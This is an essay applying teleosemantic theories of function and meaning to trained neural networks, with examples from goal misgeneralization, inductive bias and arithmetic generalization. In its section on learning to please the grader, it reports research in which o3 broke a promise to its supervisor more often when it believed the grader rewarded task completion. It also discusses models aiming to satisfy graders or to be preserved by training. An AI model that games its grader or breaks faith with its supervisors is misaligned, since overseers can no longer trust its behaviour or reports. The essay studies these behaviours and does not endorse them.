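Some philosophers keep the idea of purpose but remove the history. In *Teleosemantics without Etiology* (2014), Nanay proposes to apply teleosemantics to a narrower range of mental states and to replace the historical notion of function with a forward-looking one. What an item is for then does not depend on what its ancestors did. Swampman's heart could have the function of pumping, because pumping would help to keep him alive.

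A forward-looking theory might also explain why a hoverfly should turn in its blind spot, since turning would help it catch a female. But it has more difficulty explaining why the rat that had an infection after eating soap is supposed to avoid soap, since avoiding it will not help this rat. The same difficulty arises in arithmetic, where a useful answer can be wrong. A theory that covers fewer mental states may not apply to arithmetic, and then it would not answer Kripke.

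In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, takes a broader view of purpose. Demski suggests that a thing means what it has been optimized to reflect. A map is about a city, rather than the reverse, because someone adjusted the map to fit the city. The optimizing process can be natural selection, but Demski does not think it has to be.

James Diacoumis, a reader, objected that nothing had optimized Swampman's thoughts. In response, Demski distinguished two senses of "optimized". A thing is *historically* optimized if some process in its past selected it. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves a purpose, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming they want to win. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense.

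Demski presents this as a choice between structure and history, each with an unwelcome consequence. If structure is enough for meaning, Swampman's thoughts have meaning. But somewhere in the universe, particles of gas have probably drifted for an instant into the shape "1+1=2", and that pattern would have meaning too. If meaning requires a history, the gas means nothing, and neither do Swampman's first thoughts. Demski suggests that Swampman's brain might soon make up for the missing history by adjusting his thoughts to fit what he sees. Millikan can't accept this, because she thinks that learning produces purposes only when evolution has given the learner mechanisms for it.

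Diacoumis proposes a way to include Swampman and exclude the gas. On this proposal, a state has content if one part of a system produces it and another part uses it, as when a frog's visual system produces signals that guide its tongue. Swampman's brain has such parts, but the gas doesn't. But Diacoumis admits that without a history there may be several equally good candidates for the user of a signal, in which case the signal has no single meaning.

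Millikan's account can explain Smith's mistake better than any of these proposals. On her account, 28 is a mistake if Smith failed to learn from ordinary lessons, but not if a teacher trained him not to carry. The argument about Swamp-Jones assumes that exact duplicates in the same surroundings must mean the same thing. If that is right, two physically identical Smiths in the same surroundings must mean the same thing, whatever lessons they had.

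## Whether training gives a neural network functions

A teacher who praises the answer 28 changes how Smith adds. Training changes a neural network in a broadly similar way. A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. These calculations depend on numbers called weights, and a large network has billions of them. Engineers train the network by scoring its outputs and adjusting the weights in response.

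If training gives a neural network functions, its outputs can be right or wrong by a standard that comes from that training, as Smith's answers can be by a standard that comes from his own history. Otherwise, training gives the network only dispositions, and any standard for its outputs has to come from the people who use it.

### Output, score and adjustment

Training repeats three steps:

- The network receives an input and produces an output.
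- A formula scores the output, for example by how far it is from the right answer.
- A procedure works out how a small change to each weight would have affected the score, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that improves it.

The usual procedure is gradient descent. To see how it works, imagine a tiny network with only two weights, a and b. When it receives the numbers x and y, its output is

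(a × x) + (b × y)

Engineers want this network to output sums, and they start with the weights a = 1 and b = 0. For 2 and 3 the output is 2, which is 3 too low. Gradient descent raises both weights, perhaps to 1.06 and 0.09, and the output for 2 and 3 rises to 2.39. After many different examples, both weights settle at 1. Every output is then correct, so gradient descent stops changing the weights.

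From that point on, the weights stay at 1 because those values give the sum. If they gave anything else, the procedure would alter them. This explanation resembles the one for why there are hearts, except that hearts come from copied genes, whereas training only adjusts the network.

### What is selected when nothing is copied

Millikan's basic definition of a proper function requires copying, but a weight is a single number that changes during training, not a copy of an earlier weight. It is more like a muscle that grows with exercise than like a new heart in a new animal.

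Derived functions offer Millikan a way round this. Engineers keep copying gradient descent because it has produced networks that score well, so producing such networks is plausibly one of its proper functions. A network it produces can then have a derived function that depends on the scores in its own training. In the same way, the rat gets the purpose of avoiding soap from an inborn mechanism together with one bad meal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, makes the related point that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or design, and so has functions itself.

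On broader theories, learning can confer functions more directly. Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) lists three processes that can confer functions: natural selection, contribution to an individual's survival, and learning from feedback. Each stabilises certain dispositions, which means the dispositions persist because of their effects.

Shea includes learning as a source of functions because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that bring about their outcomes reliably in varied conditions. He does not claim that everything that persists because of its effects has a function. As Butlin explains, that rule would give a function to a gas hose leak that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to mend it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that theories based on evolution alone have trouble with language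 models, which did not evolve, and that Shea's theory avoids this.

Justin Garson's theory is stricter than Shea's but does not require copying. Garson holds that a trait can get a function through differential retention, when its effects explain why it lasted while others in the same population did not. In the developing brain, for example, some connections between nerve cells survive and competing ones disappear.

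To apply this to a neural network, we have to say what lasted. The best candidate is a combination of weights through which certain inputs lead to certain outputs. Such a combination can last through thousands of adjustments even though the values of its weights shift. It can't be an individual weight, because ordinary gradient descent doesn't remove any, or a weight's exact value, because nearly every step changes it. Butlin describes training as a process in which combinations with the right effects tend to persist and the procedure modifies the others.

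The competitors are harder to find. Gradient descent starts from one network and calculates which slightly different network would score better, rather than building many networks and keeping the best, so the rivals never exist. A follower of Garson could reply that a large network contains many such combinations, which compete for the same weights. That may be true, but it uses "population" in a looser sense than usual.

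Dropping the requirement of competitors also creates a problem. The small rock in the stream stays where it is because it holds up a larger one, just as the two weights stay at 1 because they give the sum. If holding up the larger rock isn't the small rock's function, we need a reason to treat the weights differently. A plausible reason is that gradient descent has the function of keeping what scores well, whereas the stream doesn't have the function of keeping rocks in place. In that case Shea's account is closer to Millikan's than it looks, because training gives things functions only if the training procedure already has a function itself.

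### Butlin on functions and goals

A heart has a function but no goals. Butlin argues that supervised learning likewise gives a neural network only functions, while reinforcement learning also gives it goals.

His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet assigns each image a probability for each of 1,000 categories. The training program then supplies the correct label and adjusts the weights. In time, some pattern of activity in the network begins to occur when the image shows a panda. The weights that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda" persist because the answer is correct, so they have a function. But AlexNet's answer to one image has no effect on which image comes next.

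DQN, a system from 2015, learned to play Atari video games through reinforcement learning. It received the pixels on the screen, chose a joystick move available to a human player, and then received the change in the game score. No label gave the correct move. Each move also affected what appeared on the screen next, so a move that scored no points immediately could be necessary for a high score later.

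DQN estimates how many points will eventually follow from each move, and corrects the estimate after making the move. The correction depends on this quantity:

error = R + γQ(next) − Q(now)

Here R is the number of points just earned, Q(now) is the estimate for the move just made, and Q(next) is the estimate for the best move available in the new situation. The number γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later points count for less.

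Suppose a player can either take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door. Opening the door earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10 points. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction is half the error.

- When DQN first takes the treasure, the error is 10 + 0 − 0 = 10. The estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5.
- When it next opens the door, the error is 0 + (0.9 × 5) − 0 = 4.5. The estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25.

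The estimate for the coin never rises above 1, so DQN now rates the door higher. Credit for the treasure has passed back to an earlier move that earned no points itself.

Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental. On his account, a system has a goal if its training selected outputs for what they contributed to reward over a whole episode, such as a game. A goal belongs to the whole system, whereas a function can belong to one of its features. This notion of a goal is deliberately thin and does not imply that DQN has anything in mind.

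Engineers often stop adjusting a system's weights once it plays well enough. Butlin argues that such a frozen system still has its goal, because its moves still result from training that was sensitive to later rewards. On Millikan's account, the rat would likewise still be supposed to avoid soap if it lost the ability to learn anything new.

Engineers could record DQN's moves and use supervised learning to train a second network to reproduce them. The second network might play exactly as DQN does, but Butlin's reliance on history leads him to deny that it would have a goal, because its training only compared each of its moves with DQN's and took no account of what followed. The two networks are like two Smiths who give the same answers after different lessons, though engineers could actually build the networks.

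The mimic may still have the function of winning points. If the engineers chose to copy DQN's moves because those moves won, the copied moves could have winning as their function on Millikan's definition. Butlin could accept this, because his conclusion concerns only goals.

A language model that has learned only to predict text also fails Butlin's test for having goals, because its predictions do not affect the text it receives next during training. This conclusion applies to fewer systems now than when Butlin was writing in 2022, because developers also train chatbots by reinforcement learning, often on whole answers or long series of actions. Each word or action then affects the input for the next, and the reward can depend on how the series ends.

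### Predicting text or tracking the world

In pre-training, the first stage of a language model's training, the model receives billions of passages of text and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, call this prediction the model's proximate function. They ask whether training also gives the model ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately. The relation between proximate and ultimate functions is similar to that between the hoverfly's proximal and distal rules.

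A language model never encounters the things that its training text describes, but Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this is decisive. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. Text gives a language model a similar indirect link. It is harder to show that the model's internal states have the function of carrying information about uranium, not just about the word "uranium".

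Their simpler argument appeals to fine-tuning, a later stage of training. In a simplified version, judges choose the more truthful answer from each pair, and training then makes the chosen answers more probable. Internal states that help produce true answers persist because they have that effect, and whether an answer is true depends on the world.

Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning is too marginal to determine whether a language model's outputs mean anything, since it isn't what makes these models so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning. Some simple animals have internal states that are about things, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs that mean nothing. This answers Grindrod's objection, because a short period of training can introduce a new standard of success even if it adds little ability.

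A more serious problem is that the judges choose the answers they *believe* to be true. If they share a false belief, training favours the falsehood. In one common method, the judges' choices are used to train a second network, the reward model, whose scores guide changes to the language model's weights. So training may select for truth, for the judges' approval or for a high score. Jones's lessons raised a similar question about whether she had learned to give the sum or the answer her teacher would approve.

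Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, argues that fine-tuning of this kind selects for truth, because answers lose *because* they are false or otherwise inappropriate. This is right about many answers, but the judges would also approve a false answer that fooled them and reject a true one they disbelieved. If we look only at the training process, approval therefore seems a better candidate than truth for what is selected. The case for truth is stronger if the model's functions derive from the purposes of the developers, who collected approvals to get true answers.

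Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes be enough. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising the descriptions. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers nevertheless found that its internal activity recorded whether each square was empty, held a piece of the player about to move, or held an opponent's piece. When they changed this record for one square, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

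This makes it plausible that those internal states have the function of tracking the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such cases to be limited, because a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, unlike most of what people write about.

Williams is more cautious about pre-training, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model predicted the next token. Pre-training does not discourage a false continuation of a sentence if that continuation is the most likely one. Williams concludes that the function of the whole model is to produce probable text.

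Some parts of a model could still have the function of tracking the world as a means of imitating text. For example, to imitate somebody who is bad at geography, a model might first find a country's real capital and then name a different city. Or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together.

Williams suggests an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. In ordinary text, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so a map of real capitals differs from a map of common word pairs. Researchers could alter a model's internal states to match one map or the other more closely, and see which change improves its outputs more. Improvement should mean more probable outputs for a model with only pre-training, and more true outputs for a model that developers have fine-tuned for accuracy.

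In 2023, Chen and colleagues altered internal states that seemed to record a city's latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But Williams notes that they measured whether the answers were true, although the models had only learned to predict text, and that they did not compare the effect with that of altering a rival map based on word use. The experiment shows that the states affect the models' answers, but not that they have the function of recording where cities are.

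### Functions that come from present use

After their paper appeared in its final form, Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote that the best theory of content for neural networks may differ substantially from theories developed for animals. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes one such theory. It denies that content in AI systems comes from etiological functions, which arise from a causal history of selection or learning and include Millikan's proper functions. Because networks are artefacts, which people make for their own purposes, the paper relies on deployment functions instead. An AI system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, whatever task its training involved.

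The parts of a neural network are a problem for this view because nobody plans them by hand, whereas a watchmaker intends each wheel in a watch to do something. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argued that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the parts do.

The conference paper's answer uses the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals contribute to that purpose by forming the plates. According to the paper, forming them is therefore the minerals' function. Similarly, part of a network can have a function if it contributes to what people use the whole network for,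 even if nobody knows that the part exists.

This is a good answer for parts that work, but a weaker one for a part that has never worked. On the paper's account, a part malfunctions if it fails to make its characteristic contribution. If the part has never contributed anything, something else has to determine what its characteristic contribution is. Millikan answered the same question about the malformed heart by tracing where the heart came from. For a damaged copy of a working network, we could look at the corresponding part in the original, but then we would be relying on history again.

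The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they suit research on the insides of AI systems. Researchers in this field usually want to explain why a system succeeds or fails at its present task, which may differ from the one it was trained on, and to predict and correct its failures. This is a good reason to use deployment functions there, but it does not show that networks have no other functions. Someone who wants to know why a network contains a certain part still has to look at its training.

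The two accounts also differ in how independent they make meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a network's states could mean something regardless of how people interpret them. If one company deploys a network to answer questions and another deploys the same network to write fiction, its deployment functions differ, so meaning that depends on those functions is not independent in their sense.

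### A text predictor that answers questions

Suppose a company deploys a language model to answer factual questions, although the model has learned only to predict text. Williams gives an example of how the two standards can require different answers. Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A customer then asks the model for the capital of Poland.

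| Model's answer | Judged by its training to predict text | Judged by its deployment to answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | Right, because people would most probably write this | Wrong |
| Kraków | Wrong | Right |

If the model answers "Warsaw", it has failed on the deployment account, and that failure is what matters to the customer, who wanted the capital and did not get it. The training history is more useful for finding out what went wrong. Every part of the model did what training selected it to do, so the engineers have no broken part to find. The error occurred because the company gave a text predictor a job for which prediction is sometimes not enough.

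The accounts would agree about "Warsaw" if fine-tuning for accuracy had given the model the function of answering truly and not merely of winning approval. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a model with only pre-training that, by coincidence, has exactly the same weights as a fine-tuned one. On their view, any internal states that owe their meaning to fine-tuning in the second model lack that meaning in the first. If a company deployed both models to answer questions, the deployment account would apply the same standard to both.

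Accounts of function disagree about SayCan, a robot controlled partly by a language model. The model breaks a request for help with a spilled drink into simple steps, such as finding a sponge and picking it up. The robot's successes and failures never change the model's weights, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to a robot adds nothing to what its states are about. On the deployment account, however, helping to clean up the drink is one of the model's functions, because people use it for that.

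Such disagreements may fade as a system remains in use. Companies run many copies of a successful model and withdraw models that do badly. If the company in the Polish example keeps making copies because the model's answers are usually true, answering truly helps explain why the later copies exist. By Millikan's definition, answering truly can then become one of their proper functions, although it is not yet one on the first day of deployment.

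Deployment functions cannot answer Kripke's sceptic on their own, because they depend on people's intentions, and the sceptic questions these just as he questioned the intentions of the calculator's designers. Millikan could still accept deployment functions, as she accepts the functions of tools. Functions that come from training depend less directly on intentions, because the scores changed the weights in the same way whatever the engineers had in mind. But the training program scored only finitely many outputs, and a quus-like rule also fits all of those scores.

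## What training requires of a learned system in new situations

People rarely use a trained system only on the inputs that its training program scored. When the system meets a new kind of input, we can compare its output with three things:

- what the program rewarded in training, which helps to explain why the system has its present weights;
- what the developers intended the system to do;
- what the system is disposed to do.

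Once a system scores well, the rewards, the designers' intention and the system's dispositions usually match on the training examples, but they can differ on a new case. Only the rewards and the intention are standards, because a system can't fall short of its own dispositions. But researchers often infer a system's goal from its behaviour, and so treat its dispositions as a third standard.

### A coin at the end of every level

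*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of each level and a coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin earns a reward. A program generates the levels, so a learner can practise on as many as it needs.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels where the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

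This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations even though its training feedback was correct. The feedback was correct because the program rewarded only getting the coin. If the agent had died or got stuck, that would have been a failure of capability instead.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In Millikan's terms, most of these successes are coincidences, as when the wind turns a hoverfly onto the correct heading.

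### Reading a goal off behaviour

Langosco and colleagues call the goal an agent appears to pursue its "behavioral objective". The notion is dispositional, and by this standard the agent makes no mistake. It pursues the goal of going right very well, just as Smith, who never carries, is very good at addition without carrying.

The behaviour also fits more than one goal. An agent that always runs to the end of the level may be trying to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "go right". But the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the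 coin.

The sceptic can propose further goals, such as "go right for 1,000 steps and then go left". This goal fits everything the agent can do in the game, because a level ends after 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which compares two explanations of an agent's path. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed pattern of behaviour without a goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent gets little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable. We can then work out which goal it is pursuing:

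probability of a goal, given the path ∝ (probability of the path, given the goal) × (prior probability of the goal)

They tested the method in a grid of squares. It gave a probability of over 99.9% that one simulated path, which led to where the goal had been in training, was goal-directed. For a path that merely got stuck, the probability was about 7%.

The method excludes quus-like goals through the prior probability, which is how likely we think a goal is before we see the path. In the grid, every candidate goal was to reach one particular square, so no path could have supported "reach this square until Friday and that one afterwards". The method is useful for choosing among sensible goals, but it does not explain what makes them the right candidates.

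### What Millikan's test implies about the moved coin

Millikan's test depends on what explains past success, and in CoinRun the explanation has two steps:

- The agent reached the coin because it ran right and the coin was at the right-hand end.
- It earned the reward because it touched the coin.

"Go right" is therefore a proximal rule and "get the coin" a distal one. An agent that runs past a moved coin conforms to the proximal rule but not the distal one, like a male hoverfly that turns correctly towards a pebble.

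The coin's position matters to the first step, since running right would not have led to a coin somewhere else. But it does nothing to explain the second step, because the program pays for touching the coin wherever it is. By the idle-clause argument, the distal rule is "get the coin", not "get the coin if it is at the right-hand end". (The program runs on a machine, so Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes *that* the program's rule. Millikan would have to answer with the history of the people who wrote it.)

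On this reading, the history of rewards fits the developers' intention, and only the agent's disposition differs from them. But the history does not show what the agent should have done instead. The hoverfly's history covers an untested speed because the relation that explained its earlier successes still holds at that speed. In CoinRun, the agent succeeded because running right led to the coin, and this relation no longer holds once the coin has moved. Like a healthy heart without oxygen, the agent is intact but lacks its normal conditions.

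### Purposes that a system can't detect

Someone may object that an agent can't be *supposed* to get a coin if nothing in it keeps track of coins. Tests of the critic suggest that almost nothing in this agent did.

For Millikan, something can have a purpose without detecting anything. A tortoise's shell is for protection against predators, though the shell can't detect them. But on both Millikan's and Neander's accounts of signals, if the agent doesn't respond to the coin, none of its internal states represents the coin, even if getting the coin is one of its purposes.

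Whether the agent has the coin as its goal depends on what a goal is. Butlin's thin account requires only that training selected the agent's moves for the reward they led to. If a goal must be represented, then the agent, like the shell, has a purpose but no goal. Either way, an agent that doesn't track the coin can't notice that it has missed it.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly increased how often agents went for the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels increased this further.

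This changes the agents' purposes as well as their dispositions. In one of every fifty levels, running right no longer reliably led to the coin, and some agents succeeded because they responded to the coin itself. Heading for the coin then helps explain their success, so it becomes a proximal rule. When the coin is moved, such an agent's history determines both what it should get and how it should get it.

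### Following a guide who is wrong

In CoinRun, the agent received no sign that it was doing badly until the level was over, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that did receive such signs. It moves around a three-dimensional world and has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes every time. It earns a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each incorrect one. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it.

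The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visits the spheres in an incorrect order. The agent still followed this partner, even though its input included its past rewards. It kept receiving negative rewards and usually scored worse than an agent that did nothing would have.

By Millikan's test, following the partner is a means to visiting the spheres in the correct order, because it led to rewards only because the partner knew that order. An agent that follows a bad partner therefore fails in its distal purpose. Jones's lessons left it unclear whether she was learning to give the sum or to win approval, but the agent's rewards depended on the order of the spheres, not on agreement with the partner.

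It is less clear that the agent is supposed to stop following its partner when the rewards turn negative. Stopping would have been sensible, and the agent's developers would have wanted it. But if the partner was always reliable in training, abandoning it after a bad result never helped the agent succeed. As with the moved coin, the history then determines the goal but not what to do when the usual way of reaching it fails.

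Sometimes training does settle what the agent should do, but the agent fails to learn it. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a grid earns a point for each apple and loses one each time a monster runs into it. It earns nothing for picking up a shield, but a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. The agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, it kept choosing shields over apples even when no monsters were left.

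During training, shields were useful only because they stopped monsters, so Millikan's test favours the rule "collect shields while there are monsters" over "collect shields". Agents that trained for 100 steps at a time also met situations without monsters, and they behaved much better when tested. The longer episodes helped them learn the first rule, but the shorter episodes were enough to make it the correct one.

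### Learning to please the grader

Language models often learn from a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. Like human judges, a grader can reward a wrong answer, such as a computer program that only appears to work. The rewarded behavior then differs from what the developers intended, even on the training examples.

Even when the grader is always right, no training example can reward a model for doing the task without also rewarding it for satisfying the grader, because the grader determines every reward. Moving the coin, by contrast, does separate "go right" from "get the coin", because the program still rewards getting the coin.

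Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, measured this by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They produced two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
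2. They trained two copies of the same model, one on each set.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks in which the model must either keep a promise to its supervisor or break it to finish the task.

The researchers used documents because a model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. The models came from two stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

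| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. In tests of coding style, o3 also favored the grader's preferences more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Its behavior changed little when the documents compared two authorities that were not graders, so the later models were not simply more responsive to the documents in general.

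Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved models' behaviour beyond the training domains. This is encouraging, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may also do well on tests of good behaviour, because its behaviour is directed at satisfying the grader.

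The experiment measures dispositions. The documents changed what the two copies would do, but not what o3 had been rewarded for earlier. The experiment still gives indirect evidence about the model's purposes, because a normal explanation includes *how* past successes came about. Satisfying the grader is one of o3's proximal rules if o3 earned its rewards partly by working out what the grader wanted, but not if it earned them just by solving the tasks, even if the answers were the same.

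Satisfying the grader might still be only a means to good work, as with human judges, but the case for this rests on why the developers chose the grader and kept the models it produced.

### Why variety may not be enough

The CoinRun results suggest that developers should make training more varied, but variety can favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* proposes a similar hypothesis based on a simplified model, in which enough variety allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it starts out very rare.

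For example, suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds. If it spends them all on one game, training can reinforce a trick up to 1,000 times even if the trick works only in that game. If it spends 10 rounds on each of 100 games, training can reinforce a trick that works in only one game at most 10 times. But working out what the grader rewards is useful in every game, so training can still reinforce that up to 1,000 times.

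Varied training therefore helps to exclude rules like "go right", which work only in certain surroundings, but it doesn't help to exclude a rule that works wherever there is a grader. It also favours honest skills that are useful everywhere, so the prediction doesn't imply that varied training is harmful overall.

Reward-seeking is one of several such rivals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make a family of related motivations plausible. For example, a model might aim for a high score or to be the version that training preserves. These two aims go together throughout training, so they raise the same problem as the frog.

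### Sums longer than any in training

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Barman, Naim and Asher apply Kripke's argument directly to language models, with the training data in place of Jones's past sums. They trained six models to add numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on longer ones. They counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right.

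| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67% | 15.85% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |

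These small models answer directly, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best systems of 2026 can do. But the figures show how sharply performance can fall when only the length of the numbers changes.

Kripke's argument about plus and quus does not predict what anyone will answer, although Barman and colleagues say that it predicts this collapse. The argument would apply equally to a model that added numbers of any length perfectly. A model's failure at seven digits also doesn't show that there is no fact about what it should have answered, because calling its answers failures already assumes that addition is the standard.

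The collapse is therefore evidence about whether the models learned addition, but not about what makes addition the right rule. Barman and colleagues argue more convincingly that success on a finite set of longer sums can't establish that a model has learned the general rule, since it may fail on even longer sums.

A failure can bear indirectly on what the standard is, because it may be evidence of how a model succeeded before. SmolLM may have added six-digit numbers using connections that worked only for those six positions. If so, the mechanism behind its successes doesn't extend to a seventh digit, just as a hoverfly's mechanism doesn't extend to its blind spot. We could still say that its answers scored well because they were sums, which supports addition as the standard for longer numbers, but the mechanism would add no support.

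In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave larger models an explicit rule for adding from right to left and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, with reasoning mode off, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with correct steps. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, which should have led to 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

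The model had a statement of the rule but evidently got the answer in some other way. This illustrates Wittgenstein's point that having a statement of a rule is not the same as being able to apply it. It also shows that a correct answer may not come from the rule a system appears to follow.

### A learner's preference among rules

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its training examples rather than others. It depends on the network's design and the training procedure. Shah and colleagues add that chance affects which rule a network learns, for example through its random starting weights.

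Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They report that it chose the gem 89% of the time. It isn't clear that the agent was wrong. Every object that earned a reward in training was both yellow and a line, so the training history may not determine whether the agent was supposed to look for the colour or the shape.

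A bias can outweigh some of the evidence. In another maze, the agent had to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner. It learned to go to the corner, and it kept using location as a guide even when the cheese could be several squares from the corner.

A learner's preferences need not match ours. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to prefer goals that rely on features the agents find simple, or goals they can make progress on more often. In one game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when the agents were tested with twice as many keys as chests, they still went out of their way to collect every key, though they needed only half.

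A rule that is simple for a network may also be hard to describe simply in English. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) measures the complexity of an agent's strategy by how the agent's performance varies as its weights change. The theory predicts that training jumps from simple strategies that do badly to complex ones that do well, and a grid-world experiment showed such jumps. By this kind of measure, a rule's simplicity depends on the network, just as the length of its definition depended on whether we had the words "quus" and "plive".

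If the bias changes, the same examples can lead to a different rule. Barman and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B extra information about which column each digit belonged to, but no procedure for carrying. Its accuracy on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training rose from zero to 34.20%.

An inductive bias is a disposition to acquire other dispositions. It explains which rule a network learns, but it doesn't make that rule correct. If a network had a bias towards quus, it would probably learn quus from Jones's sums, but we could still ask whether it had learned the wrong rule.

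A bias can have a purpose, however, just as gradient descent can. If engineers copy a design because its networks handle new cases well, a network that generalises from its examples in a useless way has failed, even if it got a perfect score in training. Millikan's answer for networks can be more specific than her account of human learning, because engineers record what they tried and why they kept it. But the answer is convincing only for new cases like those on which the designs proved useful. A design that engineers kept because it recognises photographs well may have no purpose that settles what to do about a moved coin.

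### Looking inside the network

Two networks can succeed on the same cases in different ways. That difference matters on Millikan's account, so looking inside a network can help settle what its purpose is when scores can't.

Suppose we train a network to give only the last digit of each sum. This is a form of modular addition, in which only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number matters, in this case 10. When we look inside, we find that the network treats each number as an angle on a dial with ten marks, 36° apart. For 68 + 59, it works as follows:

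- 68 ends in 8, which gives 8 × 36° = 288°.
- 59 ends in 9, which gives 9 × 36° = 324°.
- The total is 612°, which is one full turn and 252°.
- 252° is the seventh mark, so the answer is 7.

The sum is 127, so 7 is correct, whereas quus would give 5. Even if the network had seen only numbers below 57 in training, its successes there would have come from the same mechanism that gives 7 here, and nothing in that mechanism depends on whether a number is below 57.

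Barman and colleagues cite studies suggesting that real language models represent numbers partly in this way, using repeating patterns with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. But they also cite evidence that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one general procedure. Such a collection is closer to the child's memorised list of sums, and gives less support to any particular answer in a new case.

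Barman and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on addition, then looked for last digits in its internal activity. They used a probe, a simple formula for estimating a piece of information from that activity. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

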